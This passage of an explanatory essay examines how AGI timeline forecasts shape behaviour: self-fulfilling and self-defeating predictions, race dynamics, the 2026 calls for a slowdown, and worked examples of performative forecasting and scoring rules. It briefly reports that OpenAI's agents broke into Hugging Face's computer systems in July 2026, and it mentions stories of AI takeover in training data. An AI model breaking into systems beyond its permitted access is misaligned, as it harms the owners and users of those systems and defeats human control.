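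*Hyperstition*, a 2025 post named after a word for speaking something into existence, discusses the charge that the scenario could be self-fulfilling. It describes a friend of the author who said every day that he would buy a historic mansion, and eventually did. According to the post, this worked because he had an audience, namely himself and the family whose help he needed. On this view, a forecast of disaster should be much less self-fulfilling than a dream, because few people who hear it want it to come true. But companies might want the powerful AI without the disaster, which is what worried Kokotajlo.

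The post also discusses a newer audience, AI systems themselves. Companies train them on enormous amounts of human writing, which will include stories about AI taking over. The author doubts that anyone could talk a superhuman AI into behaving well, or keep all the frightening ideas out of its training data. Kokotajlo agreed with Sun that companies should remove his scenario from the data, but said that nobody should trust an AI whose good behaviour depended on this. He compared it to finding raccoons in the machinery of a moon rocket and said that people should take them out but still shouldn't get on the rocket.

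### Futures that leave no room for choice

In the 2022 article *Predictions Without Futures*, which *Prediction as a way of foreclosing the future* (2022) quotes at length, Sun-Ha Hong argues that predictions about AI mainly serve to justify what people want to do now by appealing to the future, so it hardly matters whether they come true. In Hong's view, repeating them makes one future look like the only possible one. It also makes present problems such as inequality seem less worth solving, since a breakthrough will supposedly make them irrelevant soon. Hong adds that these futures become more entrenched the longer they go unfulfilled.

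The history of AI fits this last claim poorly, since the field lost much of its British funding after Lighthill's 1973 report, partly because of unfulfilled promises. Hong's example from that period is Marvin Minsky proclaiming that truly intelligent machines would arrive by the 1970s, which sounds like the disputed quotation in Life magazine. Hong's argument, like the idea of "deep hype", works better for vague predictions than for forecasts that give a year and define a milestone.

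The blog post that quotes Hong extends the argument to predictions of an AI apocalypse, which close off the future more completely than any other prediction. But it also notes that people who could never agree on how AI should transform society can at least agree that they don't want to go extinct. That would make such a prediction a good basis for collective action rather than resignation.

The computer scientist Erik Larson worried about the effect on researchers. In his 2021 book *The Myth of Artificial Intelligence*, he argued that nobody knew how to make a machine guess at good explanations the way people do, and that belief in AI's inevitable arrival hid this gap. If success is only a matter of time, researchers can keep extending existing methods instead of looking for the missing idea. Companies have since extended those methods much further than Larson's argument would suggest was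 possible, which counts heavily against his view of the technology. His point about research culture is harder to test, because nobody can count the ideas researchers would otherwise have had.

The philosopher Petr Jedlička thinks many scenarios leave out the people who would resist. *Why do we need social singularity?* (Jedlička, 2026) examines two accounts from 2025, one by Atoosa Kasirzadeh and one by Jan Kulveit and colleagues, in which people gradually lose control of society. In both, events feed back on one another, but always in ways that increase the danger. Few people organise, strike or revolt. Jedlička finds this implausible, given that English textile workers smashed power looms in 1811 and 1812, farm workers attacked threshing machines in the 1830s, and screenwriters demanded protection from AI in 2023.

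Jedlička proposes the term "social singularity" for an upheaval that people cause because they expect superhuman AI, possibly long before anyone builds it. Such an upheaval could slow, redirect or stop the technology, making the expectation self-defeating. But he doesn't say how likely this is, and he accepts that the authorities might suppress a revolt and come out stronger, and that the machine-breakers' direct impact was often short-lived. A scenario can therefore leave out protest and still be right about the technology, though its readers may get the impression that nobody will object.

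Alexander told Patel in 2025 that the net approval rating of the fictional AI company in *AI 2027* falls to about −40 or −50. But the team expected this hostility to have little political effect. They forecast that only 4% of Americans would name AI as the country's most important problem in 2027, partly because companies would keep its scariest abilities secret.

### Racing because a rival will get there anyway

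Politicians and company leaders have often given rivalry as a reason not to slow AI development. In September 2026 President Trump rejected calls for a slowdown because he feared losing ground to China, according to Homeland Security Newswire's *Big AI Wants to Slow Down AI Research*. That November, Amodei wrote that stopping or pausing was "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states must not build the technology first. Even Kokotajlo, who put the chance of an AI catastrophe at about 70%, told Patel in 2025 that the United States couldn't "just unilaterally slow down" and let China take the lead.

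The argument in these statements depends on when the decisive AI will arrive, though none of them gives a year. Amodei estimates that American companies are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese ones. Suppose a company is nine months ahead and pauses for a year. If the decisive AI is 18 months away for the company, it is 27 months away for the rival, so with the pause the rival gets there three months before the company. If the decisive AI is fifteen years away, a pause this year will probably have little effect on who is ahead at the end. The nearer the date, the more a company seems to lose by holding back alone, even though the danger is also closer.

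The belief that a rival will build advanced AI anyway is a reason to seek an agreement to slow down, and it doesn't imply that racing is the best response. Suppose the chance of a catastrophe is 20% if two companies race, 19% if only one slows down, and 5% if both do. An agreement to slow down would then remove three-quarters of the risk, even though either company would barely reduce it by slowing down alone.

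How hard it would be to reach an agreement depends on what the companies want. A company that cares more about the drop from 19% to 5% than about winning will slow down once it is sure its rival is doing the same, so two such companies mainly need a way to check on each other. A company that cares more about winning will race whatever its rival does. If both companies care more about winning, they face a true prisoner's dilemma, and somebody has to enforce the agreement. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) calls the AI companies' position a prisoner's dilemma.

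A near date also leaves less time to negotiate. According to Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced*, Anthropic suggested a global mechanism for slowing or pausing AI in June 2026, loosely modelled on arms-control agreements on intermediate-range nuclear missiles. The United States and the Soviet Union took six years, from 1981 to 1987, to agree on their treaty banning such missiles. If a superhuman AI researcher arrives in 2027, a negotiation that long would end years too late. Officials who believe the forecast could reasonably decide to negotiate much faster, but they could also decide that there is no point in starting.

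Anthropic defends its part in the race by saying that it sets an example of responsible practice, which rivals copy to attract staff and customers. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz objects that the company is racing to build superintelligence to do this, which also pushes others to build it faster. Amodei himself accepts that a company could set the same example from second place. If so, wanting to be a good influence can't by itself justify trying to stay in front.

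### Distant dates as a reason to wait

Officials have used distant dates to justify doing little. In October 2016 a White House report, *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence*, agreed with industry experts that general AI was at least decades away, and concluded that long-term worries about superintelligence should have little effect on current policy. It also argued that addressing risks that were already visible was the best preparation for later ones. In March 2017 Steven Mnuchin, then US Treasury secretary, said that AI was 50 to 100 years from taking over American jobs and wasn't even on his radar screen.

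An official who hears only a median date can easily wait too long. The 2023 survey of AI researchers gave a median date of 2047 for HLMI, but also a 20% chance by 2031. An official who knew only the median might have put off preparing until the late 2030s. How soon to start depends on the chance that HLMI arrives early and on how long the preparations will take.

Waiting can still be sensible, because people who prepare very early may prepare for the wrong technology. Alexander told Patel that AI safety researchers hadn't really expected large language models. According to Kokotajlo, many of them thought in 2015 that human-level AI would come from systems that learned to win video games and only later learned English. This probably made some of their work at the time less useful. Other preparations, such as training officials to understand AI, don't depend much on how the technology turns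 out.

Forecasts of early arrival can also lead people to neglect the more distant future. A commenter on *Consider chilling out in 2028*, a 2025 post on the forum LessWrong, points out that this can happen even if everyone's forecast is right. Suppose ten funders all correctly estimate a 70% chance of AGI within ten years, and each funds the one project it thinks most useful. All ten may choose projects that produce results within the decade, and then nobody is preparing for the 30% chance that AGI comes later. The funders would do better to check what the others are supporting.

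### What happens to people who believe the dates

*Consider chilling out in 2028* is about the effects of fear on people worried about AI. Its author, who joined the LessWrong community in 2011, thinks the community has had much the same strategy for two decades, which is to frighten people into action. The author argues that this makes sense in a burning house, but not in one sinking into quicksand over decades, because people can't stay alarmed for that long and end up exhausted and in the same danger. The author has heard people say there is no point in saving for retirement, and ask whether it is ethical to have children who probably won't grow up.

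The author suspects that some of the fear comes from early trauma that people project onto the world, and admits that this would be hard to disprove. Whether or not this is true, the author proposes that people pause and reconsider their focus on doom if life in January 2028 still feels much as it did in 2025.

Several commenters thought that 2028 was the wrong year. One said that most people they knew with fairly short timelines thought 2032 to 2037 the most likely period, so an uneventful 2028 would be little evidence of whether they were right. Another wanted to do the opposite, relaxing now and working hardest when the end is near. If the AI Futures Project's current dates are right, people who follow the post's advice could relax at the wrong time.

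The commenters' own experiences vary. One had become calmer about AI because of the risk of burnout. Another had worked about as hard as possible since 2015 and wouldn't work much differently if AGI were five years closer or fifteen years further away. A third had needed about a decade to get over the despair of learning about the risk, along with guilt about other things, and felt more useful afterwards. Kokotajlo wrote that it had been really nice, psychologically, to see his forecast dates move later again, which they hadn't done between 2020 and 2024. His relief suggests that the dates affect how forecasters feel, but he kept working on the problem in both periods.

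One commenter suggested that believing in doom can be comforting, because unpaid bills and dirty dishes hardly matter if the world is about to end. Somebody who wants to avoid them therefore has a motive to believe in an early date. In that case, the resignation would come first and the forecast would serve as an excuse. It is hard to tell from interviews with people who already believe in an early date whether the forecast caused their resignation.

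All of this evidence is anecdotal and comes from people who chose to write on one forum, where fear of AI is unusually common. It doesn't show how many others have stopped saving, dropped out of university or become depressed because of a forecast. Hoes and Gilardi's experiments with headlines measured what people worried about, but not whether they gave up on anything. A useful survey would ask people when they expect advanced AI to arrive and about their savings, career plans and mental health, and ask them again after a widely publicised forecast had changed.

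Holly Elmore, who leads the campaign group PauseAI US, complains that people discuss dates instead of acting. She thinks the subject attracts them because it feels like a game with a right answer. In her view, most changes to a forecast shouldn't affect what anyone does, and a plan that needs revising each time a new model comes out is too fragile. She would rather people called their representatives. Elmore accepts that a good forecast can help with outreach, and gives *AI 2027* as an example.

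She has also seen people abandon good projects because they wouldn't reach their peak before the median date. Suppose a project would do two units of good in 2027, three in 2028 and five in 2029. Someone whose median is the end of 2028 drops it for a faster project, which does no good in 2027, while they set it up, and three units in 2028. By the end of 2028 they have achieved three units instead of five. They have also lost the five units from 2029, which they had an even chance of needing.

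A commenter who agreed with Elmore about medians replied that better forecasts would still be very useful, because most people who will make important decisions about AI don't yet believe that it could soon become extremely powerful. The commenter added that forecasts have already drawn some governments' attention to the risk, and thought that a specific forecast could rouse people who feel that AI is vaguely inevitable and that they can only hope for the best. Huang worried about the opposite effect, that specific details make the outcome seem settled.

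Elmore's advice suits some plans better than others. She can largely ignore the dates because a campaign to pause AI makes sense whether AGI is three years away or fifteen, but a student choosing between a six-year doctorate and a job needs to take them into account.

### The calls for a slowdown in 2026

Forecasts moved much earlier in 2026, and by November Lifland and colleagues expected a superhuman AI researcher in 2027. Many of the people closest to the technology called for restraint that year, which suggests that near dates do not usually make people give up.

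In June, Amodei argued in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that political institutions had to react much faster, comparing them to Treebeard, the talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a day to say hello. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into the computer systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI paused its model training, and Altman said that companies might have to pace AI development to give society time to adapt. That summer, more than 1,100 people signed the letter "Pacing the Frontier", and The AI Daily Brief lists Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI among them. One signatory, Leo Gao of OpenAI, compared the coming intelligence explosion to a runaway nuclear chain reaction and said that people had to coordinate to survive.

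By early September, companies had made some temporary changes to their pace. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Fortune (2026) that the changes were a good first step but the industry needed predictable slowdowns that outsiders could verify. Later that month, Amodei called on AI companies, including his own, to slow down, and Altman and Musk agreed.

On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic was delaying the training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. According to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, he said no particular incident had prompted the delay and the company wanted to hold itself to a higher safety standard. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) reports that dozens of engineers had already moved from improving the models' abilities to working on safety and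 security, and that more than 100 other employees were following. Smaller-scale research continued, so the company lost less than six weeks of progress. A few hours after Amodei's announcement, Altman and Brockman proposed flexible limits on how much smarter than people a superintelligence could become.

The calls for a slowdown began months before METR's report on Anthropic and the November forecasts for 2027 that followed it, so those forecasts can't have started the movement. Other forecasts of near dates were already circulating when the calls began, and they may have contributed. The delay came less than a month after the report and the November forecasts, but that timing alone doesn't show that the forecasts caused it.

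The break-in at Hugging Face could explain much of the alarm. Altman described it as the first security breach he had felt "viscerally", and people often react more strongly to something that has happened than to a probability. Rapid progress could also have produced both the early forecasts and the alarm, without either causing the other. Anthropic's leaders could see the results from their own unreleased models, and METR's staff had been working inside the company since August, so both groups could tell that AI was improving quickly without an outside forecast.

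Anthropic may also have had commercial motives. An analysis from Fudan University interprets its slowdown proposal as part of a long effort to build a reputation for safety that strengthens its market position. The company had listed its shares on 19 November, and they rose 15.9% on the day Amodei announced the delay. The rise doesn't prove that he did it for the money, but the delay evidently didn't deter investors. In June the mathematician Noah Giansiracusa had told Scientific American that he didn't think Anthropic's earlier proposal was a genuine call to slow down.

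Amodei's own expectations about timing probably played a part. He called this the "most treacherous stretch of the journey", which he is unlikely to have written if he thought superhuman AI was decades away. But he could have reached that view without reading anyone else's forecast. To show that published dates made a difference, researchers would need something like internal messages from before and after a forecast appeared, or a comparison with similar companies whose leaders hadn't seen it.

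These events refute the strongest version of the resignation argument, because some people who expected superhuman AI very soon tried harder to control it. But the heads of AI companies can delay a training run, and Huang was worried about readers who can't. The letter's 1,100 signatures also leave out anyone who read the same forecasts and gave up, because they would have had no reason to sign.

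## Whether a forecast's social effects count against its truth

Some critics go further and argue that because timelines are so useful to the people who state them, nobody should trust the dates. The best version of the argument runs like this:

1. Timelines persist because they are useful. A near date can help a company raise money or a campaigner find an audience.
2. A belief that persists because it is useful need not follow the evidence.
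3. Timelines therefore deserve little trust as estimates of when AGI will arrive.

This doesn't require anyone to lie. Belsunces Gonçalves, like O'Sullivan, thinks promoters benefit from presenting AGI as near enough to justify investment and light regulation now, but far enough away to delay accountability.

### Testing the premises

A forecast's usefulness can affect which dates people hear, even if every forecaster is honest. Suppose three forecasters expect AGI by 2030 and seven expect it later. If journalists quote each member of the first group four times as often as each member of the second, 12 of every 19 quotations (63%) will come from the 30% of forecasters who expect AGI by 2030.

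That is a good reason to distrust impressions formed from headlines, but a weaker objection to surveys, which also include sceptics. Usefulness also doesn't explain some changes in the forecasts, such as the shift toward earlier dates in the AI Impacts surveys or Kokotajlo and Lifland's shift toward later ones in 2025.

The second premise is true, but some forecasts are useful only if they are accurate. A chip maker that planned a factory around Moore's law would have lost money if the law had failed. A speaker who only needs to raise money this year has much less to lose if the date they forecast is wrong.

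Even if both premises were true of every timeline, they would show only that the popularity of early dates isn't evidence that those dates are right. They would give no reason to think AGI by 2030 is less likely than it seemed before anyone forecast a date.

### The genetic fallacy

People commit the genetic fallacy when they judge a claim true or false by its origin instead of by the reasons for it. An example is "AI companies profit from the belief that AGI is near, so it isn't near." The conclusion doesn't follow, because companies profiting from the belief doesn't make AGI harder to build.

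Who makes a forecast does matter when a listener has only the speaker's word to go on. Suppose a listener gives a 30% chance of AGI by 2035, and then a company head says it will arrive by then. The listener thinks the company head would be 90% likely to say so if it were true and 80% likely if it were false, so the listener's estimate should rise only to 33%. Suppose instead that the speaker is an evaluator with no stake in the matter, who would be 80% likely to say so if it were true and 40% likely if it were false. The estimate should then rise to 46%.

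The company head's bias makes the statement nearly worthless as evidence, but doesn't make it evidence against AGI. If the company head instead said that AGI would take longer, the estimate should fall to 18%, because someone with a motive to give early dates would rarely say this without a good reason.

Readers need not discount an argument or a dataset because of its source if anyone can check it. titotal found the flaws in the *AI 2027* timelines model by reading its code, and they would have been flaws no matter who wrote it. Sarma and colleagues disclose that AI models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic did most of the drafting of their report on AGI forecasts, while human researchers directed the work and checked the facts. A reader who suspects that the drafting favours the views of the models' makers can check the report against its sources.

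A suspicious motive is still a good reason to check carefully, especially for missing evidence, because a publisher can mislead people with accurate data by withholding unwelcome results. Readers also have to take some published evidence partly on trust, such as METR's assessment of Anthropic, which the company heavily redacted.

### Philosophical disagreements about technology

Checking the evidence may not settle much if people disagree about something deeper. Fisher and Severini (2025), in *Making AI Inevitable*, argue that disputes over whether AGI will transform society rest mainly on views about history and technology, which technical knowledge can't settle. They identify three underlying questions:

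- Is intelligence possible outside biology, and could people recognise it?
- Over what span of time can people sensibly study and predict technological change?
- Will innovation keep accelerating, continue at a steady pace or stagnate?

Their clearest example is a long argument between Ray Kurzweil and Theodore Modis, whose research supplied much of the data in Kurzweil's 2005 book. Kurzweil sees exponential growth in the long history of technology, while Modis sees the middle of an S-curve that will level off. Both kinds of curve have misled people. In 1909 the historian Henry Adams, starting from the growth of coal mining, predicted that progress would resemble "a straight line to infinity" by 2025. In 2005 Modis used an S-curve to predict that internet use would level off at about 72%, but in the United States it has reached about 92%.

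Fisher and Severini conclude that people who expect AGI soon carry a heavy burden of argument, because they must show that non-biological intelligence is feasible, that history follows stable patterns and that technology will keep growing exponentially. This is a fair criticism of Kurzweil, who traced his law back to the beginning of the universe, but it applies less well to many current forecasts. The Forecasting Research Institute defines AGI by how well a system performs professional tasks, so its panelists don't have to decide whether a machine is truly intelligent. Forecasts that extend METR's time horizons require about nine or ten more doublings, which could happen before growth levels off.

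The question about innovation is also partly empirical, since measurements like METR's could eventually show whether AI speeds up research faster than ideas get harder to find. Philosophical views probably matter most on questions that measurements can't resolve, such as how much of a job will remain once AI passes every test.

Fisher and Severini also question the expert surveys Bostrom relied on in 2014, including the one he conducted with Müller. They suspect that older beliefs about the singularity shaped the answers, and that the survey format made those beliefs look scientific. Their suspicion is a good reason to give Müller and Bostrom's survey less weight, because so many of its respondents came from AGI conferences. It is a much weaker objection to the AI Impacts surveys.

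Their last point is about causes rather than evidence. They write that if AGI does become inevitable, it will largely be because enough powerful competitors believed it was.

### When a forecast changes the outcome

The sociologist Robert Merton named such beliefs in *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy* (1948). He defined a self-fulfilling prophecy as a false belief that leads people to act in ways that make it true. Predicting the return of Halley's comet doesn't affect its orbit, he observed, but a rumour can ruin a bank. In his invented example, a sound bank fails in 1932 because depositors hear that it is insolvent and rush to withdraw their money. The prophet can then cite events as proof of having been right, which Merton called a "reign of error". He called a self-defeating prediction a "suicidal prophecy".

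A forecast of AGI can influence its own outcome more than a forecast of a comet's arrival can, but less than a forecast of a bank's failure can. Belief alone can make a sound bank fail. It can't produce a machine that nobody knows how to build, though it can attract money and staff, which may bring the date forward.

Biggs (2011), in *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies*, tests whether a prophecy is self-fulfilling by asking whether a different belief would have led to a different outcome. If everyone had expected AGI in 2060, companies would probably have bought fewer chips, and AGI would probably arrive later. Biggs also requires that at least some of the people involved don't realise that their belief helped to cause the result. AI companies know that their spending speeds up AI, so a correct forecast of early AGI might not count as a self-fulfilling prophecy in this strict sense.

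A forecast's social effects are hard to prove outside an experiment. Psychologists have chosen pupils at random, told teachers that these pupils had unusually high potential, and then compared the pupils' later results with their classmates'. But nobody can randomly assign beliefs about AGI to the whole technology industry.

### How a public forecast can still be correct

In 1928 the economist Oskar Morgenstern argued that economic forecasting was impossible using only economics and statistics, because any forecast with enough authority would change the economy it described. *Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) explains how later economists answered him. Grunberg and Modigliani (1954), in *The Predictability of Social Events*, and Herbert Simon, in a paper on election forecasts published the same year, showed that a correct public forecast can still exist. The forecaster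 has to find a number that will be right after people have reacted to it.

Let p be the announced chance of AGI by 2030, and q the chance that results from announcing it. Suppose first that forecasts attract investment, so that q = 0.2 + 0.4p. The forecast comes true when p and q are equal:

p = 0.2 + 0.4p, so 0.6p = 0.2 and p = 1/3.

Now suppose that forecasts alarm governments into slowing AI down, so that q = 0.6 − 0.5p. Setting q = p gives 1.5p = 0.6, so p = 0.4.

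| Announced chance | Resulting chance if forecasts attract investment | Resulting chance if forecasts alarm governments |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 20% | 60% |
| 33% | 33% | 43% |
| 40% | 36% | 40% |
| 80% | 52% | 20% |

When forecasts attract investment, announcing an 80% chance of AGI makes AGI more likely, but the forecast is still wrong. If the announcement instead alarms governments into slowing AI development, 80% is far too high, though the forecaster may have wanted that effect.

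The size of the effect matters too. *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* (2022) includes a model in which the chance of an event after a forecast is a weighted average of the announced chance and the original one. The investment example fits this model if the original chance is one in three and the announcement has a weight of 40%. A forecaster who announces the original chance will then be right. With a weight of 2%, announcing 80% raises the chance only from 33% to 34%.

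The 1954 result assumes that the outcome has upper and lower limits, as a probability does, and that the response is continuous, meaning that a tiny change in the forecast never makes the outcome jump. On a graph of q against p, the correct forecasts lie on the diagonal where q equals p. The response curve can't start below this diagonal, because q can't be less than 0, or finish above it, because q can't be more than 1. An unbroken curve must therefore meet the diagonal somewhere.

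When people act on a forecast only if it passes a sharp threshold, it can be impossible for any forecast to be right. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2025) gives an example in which officials impose social distancing only if the forecast chance of many Covid cases is above 50%. Above 50%, distancing prevents the cases; otherwise nobody acts and the cases come, so no forecast is right. A government that halted AI development whenever an official forecast passed 50% could create the same problem.

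Such thresholds may be rare. If different officials act at different levels, or the forecaster is unsure where the threshold is, the response is smoother and a correct forecast may exist. Grunberg (1986) argued in *Predictability and Reflexivity* that at least one correct forecast exists in most cases where public predictions defeat themselves. But Jordan (1980) found in *On the predictability of economic events* that, even in well-behaved economies, a statistically correct forecast may not exist unless it uses a very narrow class of data.

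A forecaster may be unable to find a correct forecast even when one exists. Palacio-Vera (2023) points out in *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions* that Grunberg and Modigliani's forecaster has to know how people will respond to the forecast, including how much they will believe it. With AI, nobody knows whether forecasts of early arrival speed up or slow down development overall.

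There may also be several correct forecasts. In a bank run, depositors want to do whatever the others do, so many predictions could come true if everyone believed them. If investors will fund AGI only when they expect others to fund it, a published forecast of either 10% or 80% might prove correct. The forecaster couldn't use evidence about the technology to decide between them, and would instead be choosing which future to encourage. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner call this "steering", as opposed to learning what is likely to happen.

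Steering can also distort scores. The Brier score rewards honesty only if the forecast doesn't affect the result. In the investment example, a forecaster who announces the correct figure of one in three has an expected score of 0.222. Announcing 0% gives a better (lower) expected score of 0.200, because it reduces the real chance to 20% and so makes the outcome easier to predict. *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (2023) shows that, under fairly mild assumptions, the forecast with the best expected score is almost never the correct one.

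### Forecasts as part of the system

Sarma and colleagues tell officials to treat AGI forecasts as influences on a system that responds to expectations. In their account, optimistic forecasts attract funding and talent and make regulation seem urgent, while pessimistic ones may reduce investment or make people complacent. They think these effects can also be useful, since a shared timeline can help people coordinate safety research, infrastructure and regulation.

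They worry that forecasters and AI companies may make the same mistakes because they belong to the same social networks and have similar incentives. This weakens their finding that the move toward earlier dates is more convincing because it appears across independent methods. They also rate investment as a robust signal that the industry expects rapid progress. But if forecasts attract investment, someone who treats spending on data centres as separate confirmation of a company head's early date may be counting the same belief twice.

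### What a neutral forecast could be

Every public forecast has some effect, and nearly all people who spend years studying AGI have hopes or fears about it. It is therefore more useful to call a forecast neutral if the forecaster would have given the same probabilities whatever they wanted listeners to do. Outsiders can't observe that directly, but several practices make it easier to judge.

| Practice | Criticism it answers | Remaining problem |
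|---|---|---|
| State the conditions | The forecast makes the outcome seem inevitable | The forecaster can blame a miss on a condition that failed |
| Give probabilities for the full range of dates | The forecaster chose the most dramatic year | Other people may still quote a single year |
| Make near-term predictions and score them | Nobody can hold the forecaster to account for decades | Short-term accuracy may not carry over to AGI |
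| Publish the model and data | The date reflects the forecaster's interests or friends | Many inputs are still matters of judgement |
| Write scenarios that show the effect of choices | Readers feel helpless, as Huang objected | The author decides which choices to include |

When a forecaster publishes a model, critics can examine it, which is better than examining the forecaster's motives. A company head who names a year in an interview usually publishes no model, so listeners have to treat the date as testimony and discount it for bias.

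Conditional forecasts can also solve the threshold problem. If a forecaster gives one probability of AGI by 2030 without government intervention and another with it, both figures can be right whatever the government decides. Boeken and colleagues compare this to how the UN's climate panel projects temperatures for several levels of greenhouse gas emissions.

This works only if the forecast affects the outcome entirely through the stated condition. If the forecast also attracts investment, the forecaster would need to give separate figures for different levels of spending. Boeken and colleagues also prove that ordinary scoring rules can still reward incorrect forecasts. For example, a forecaster might gain by steering officials toward the choice with the more predictable result.

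This problem affects near-term predictions less, because people have little time to react. Some Covid researchers kept their forecasts short-term for that reason. A forecast of next month's benchmark scores can hardly change them, but it is much less informative about AGI.

None of these practices stops an early date from encouraging rivals to race. A careful forecast might even encourage them more than a vague one, because more people would believe it. Forecasters who fear this could share their estimates privately with officials, but then outsiders couldn't check them. The danger of a race is a reason to think hard about whether and how to publish a date, but it isn't evidence that the date is wrong.
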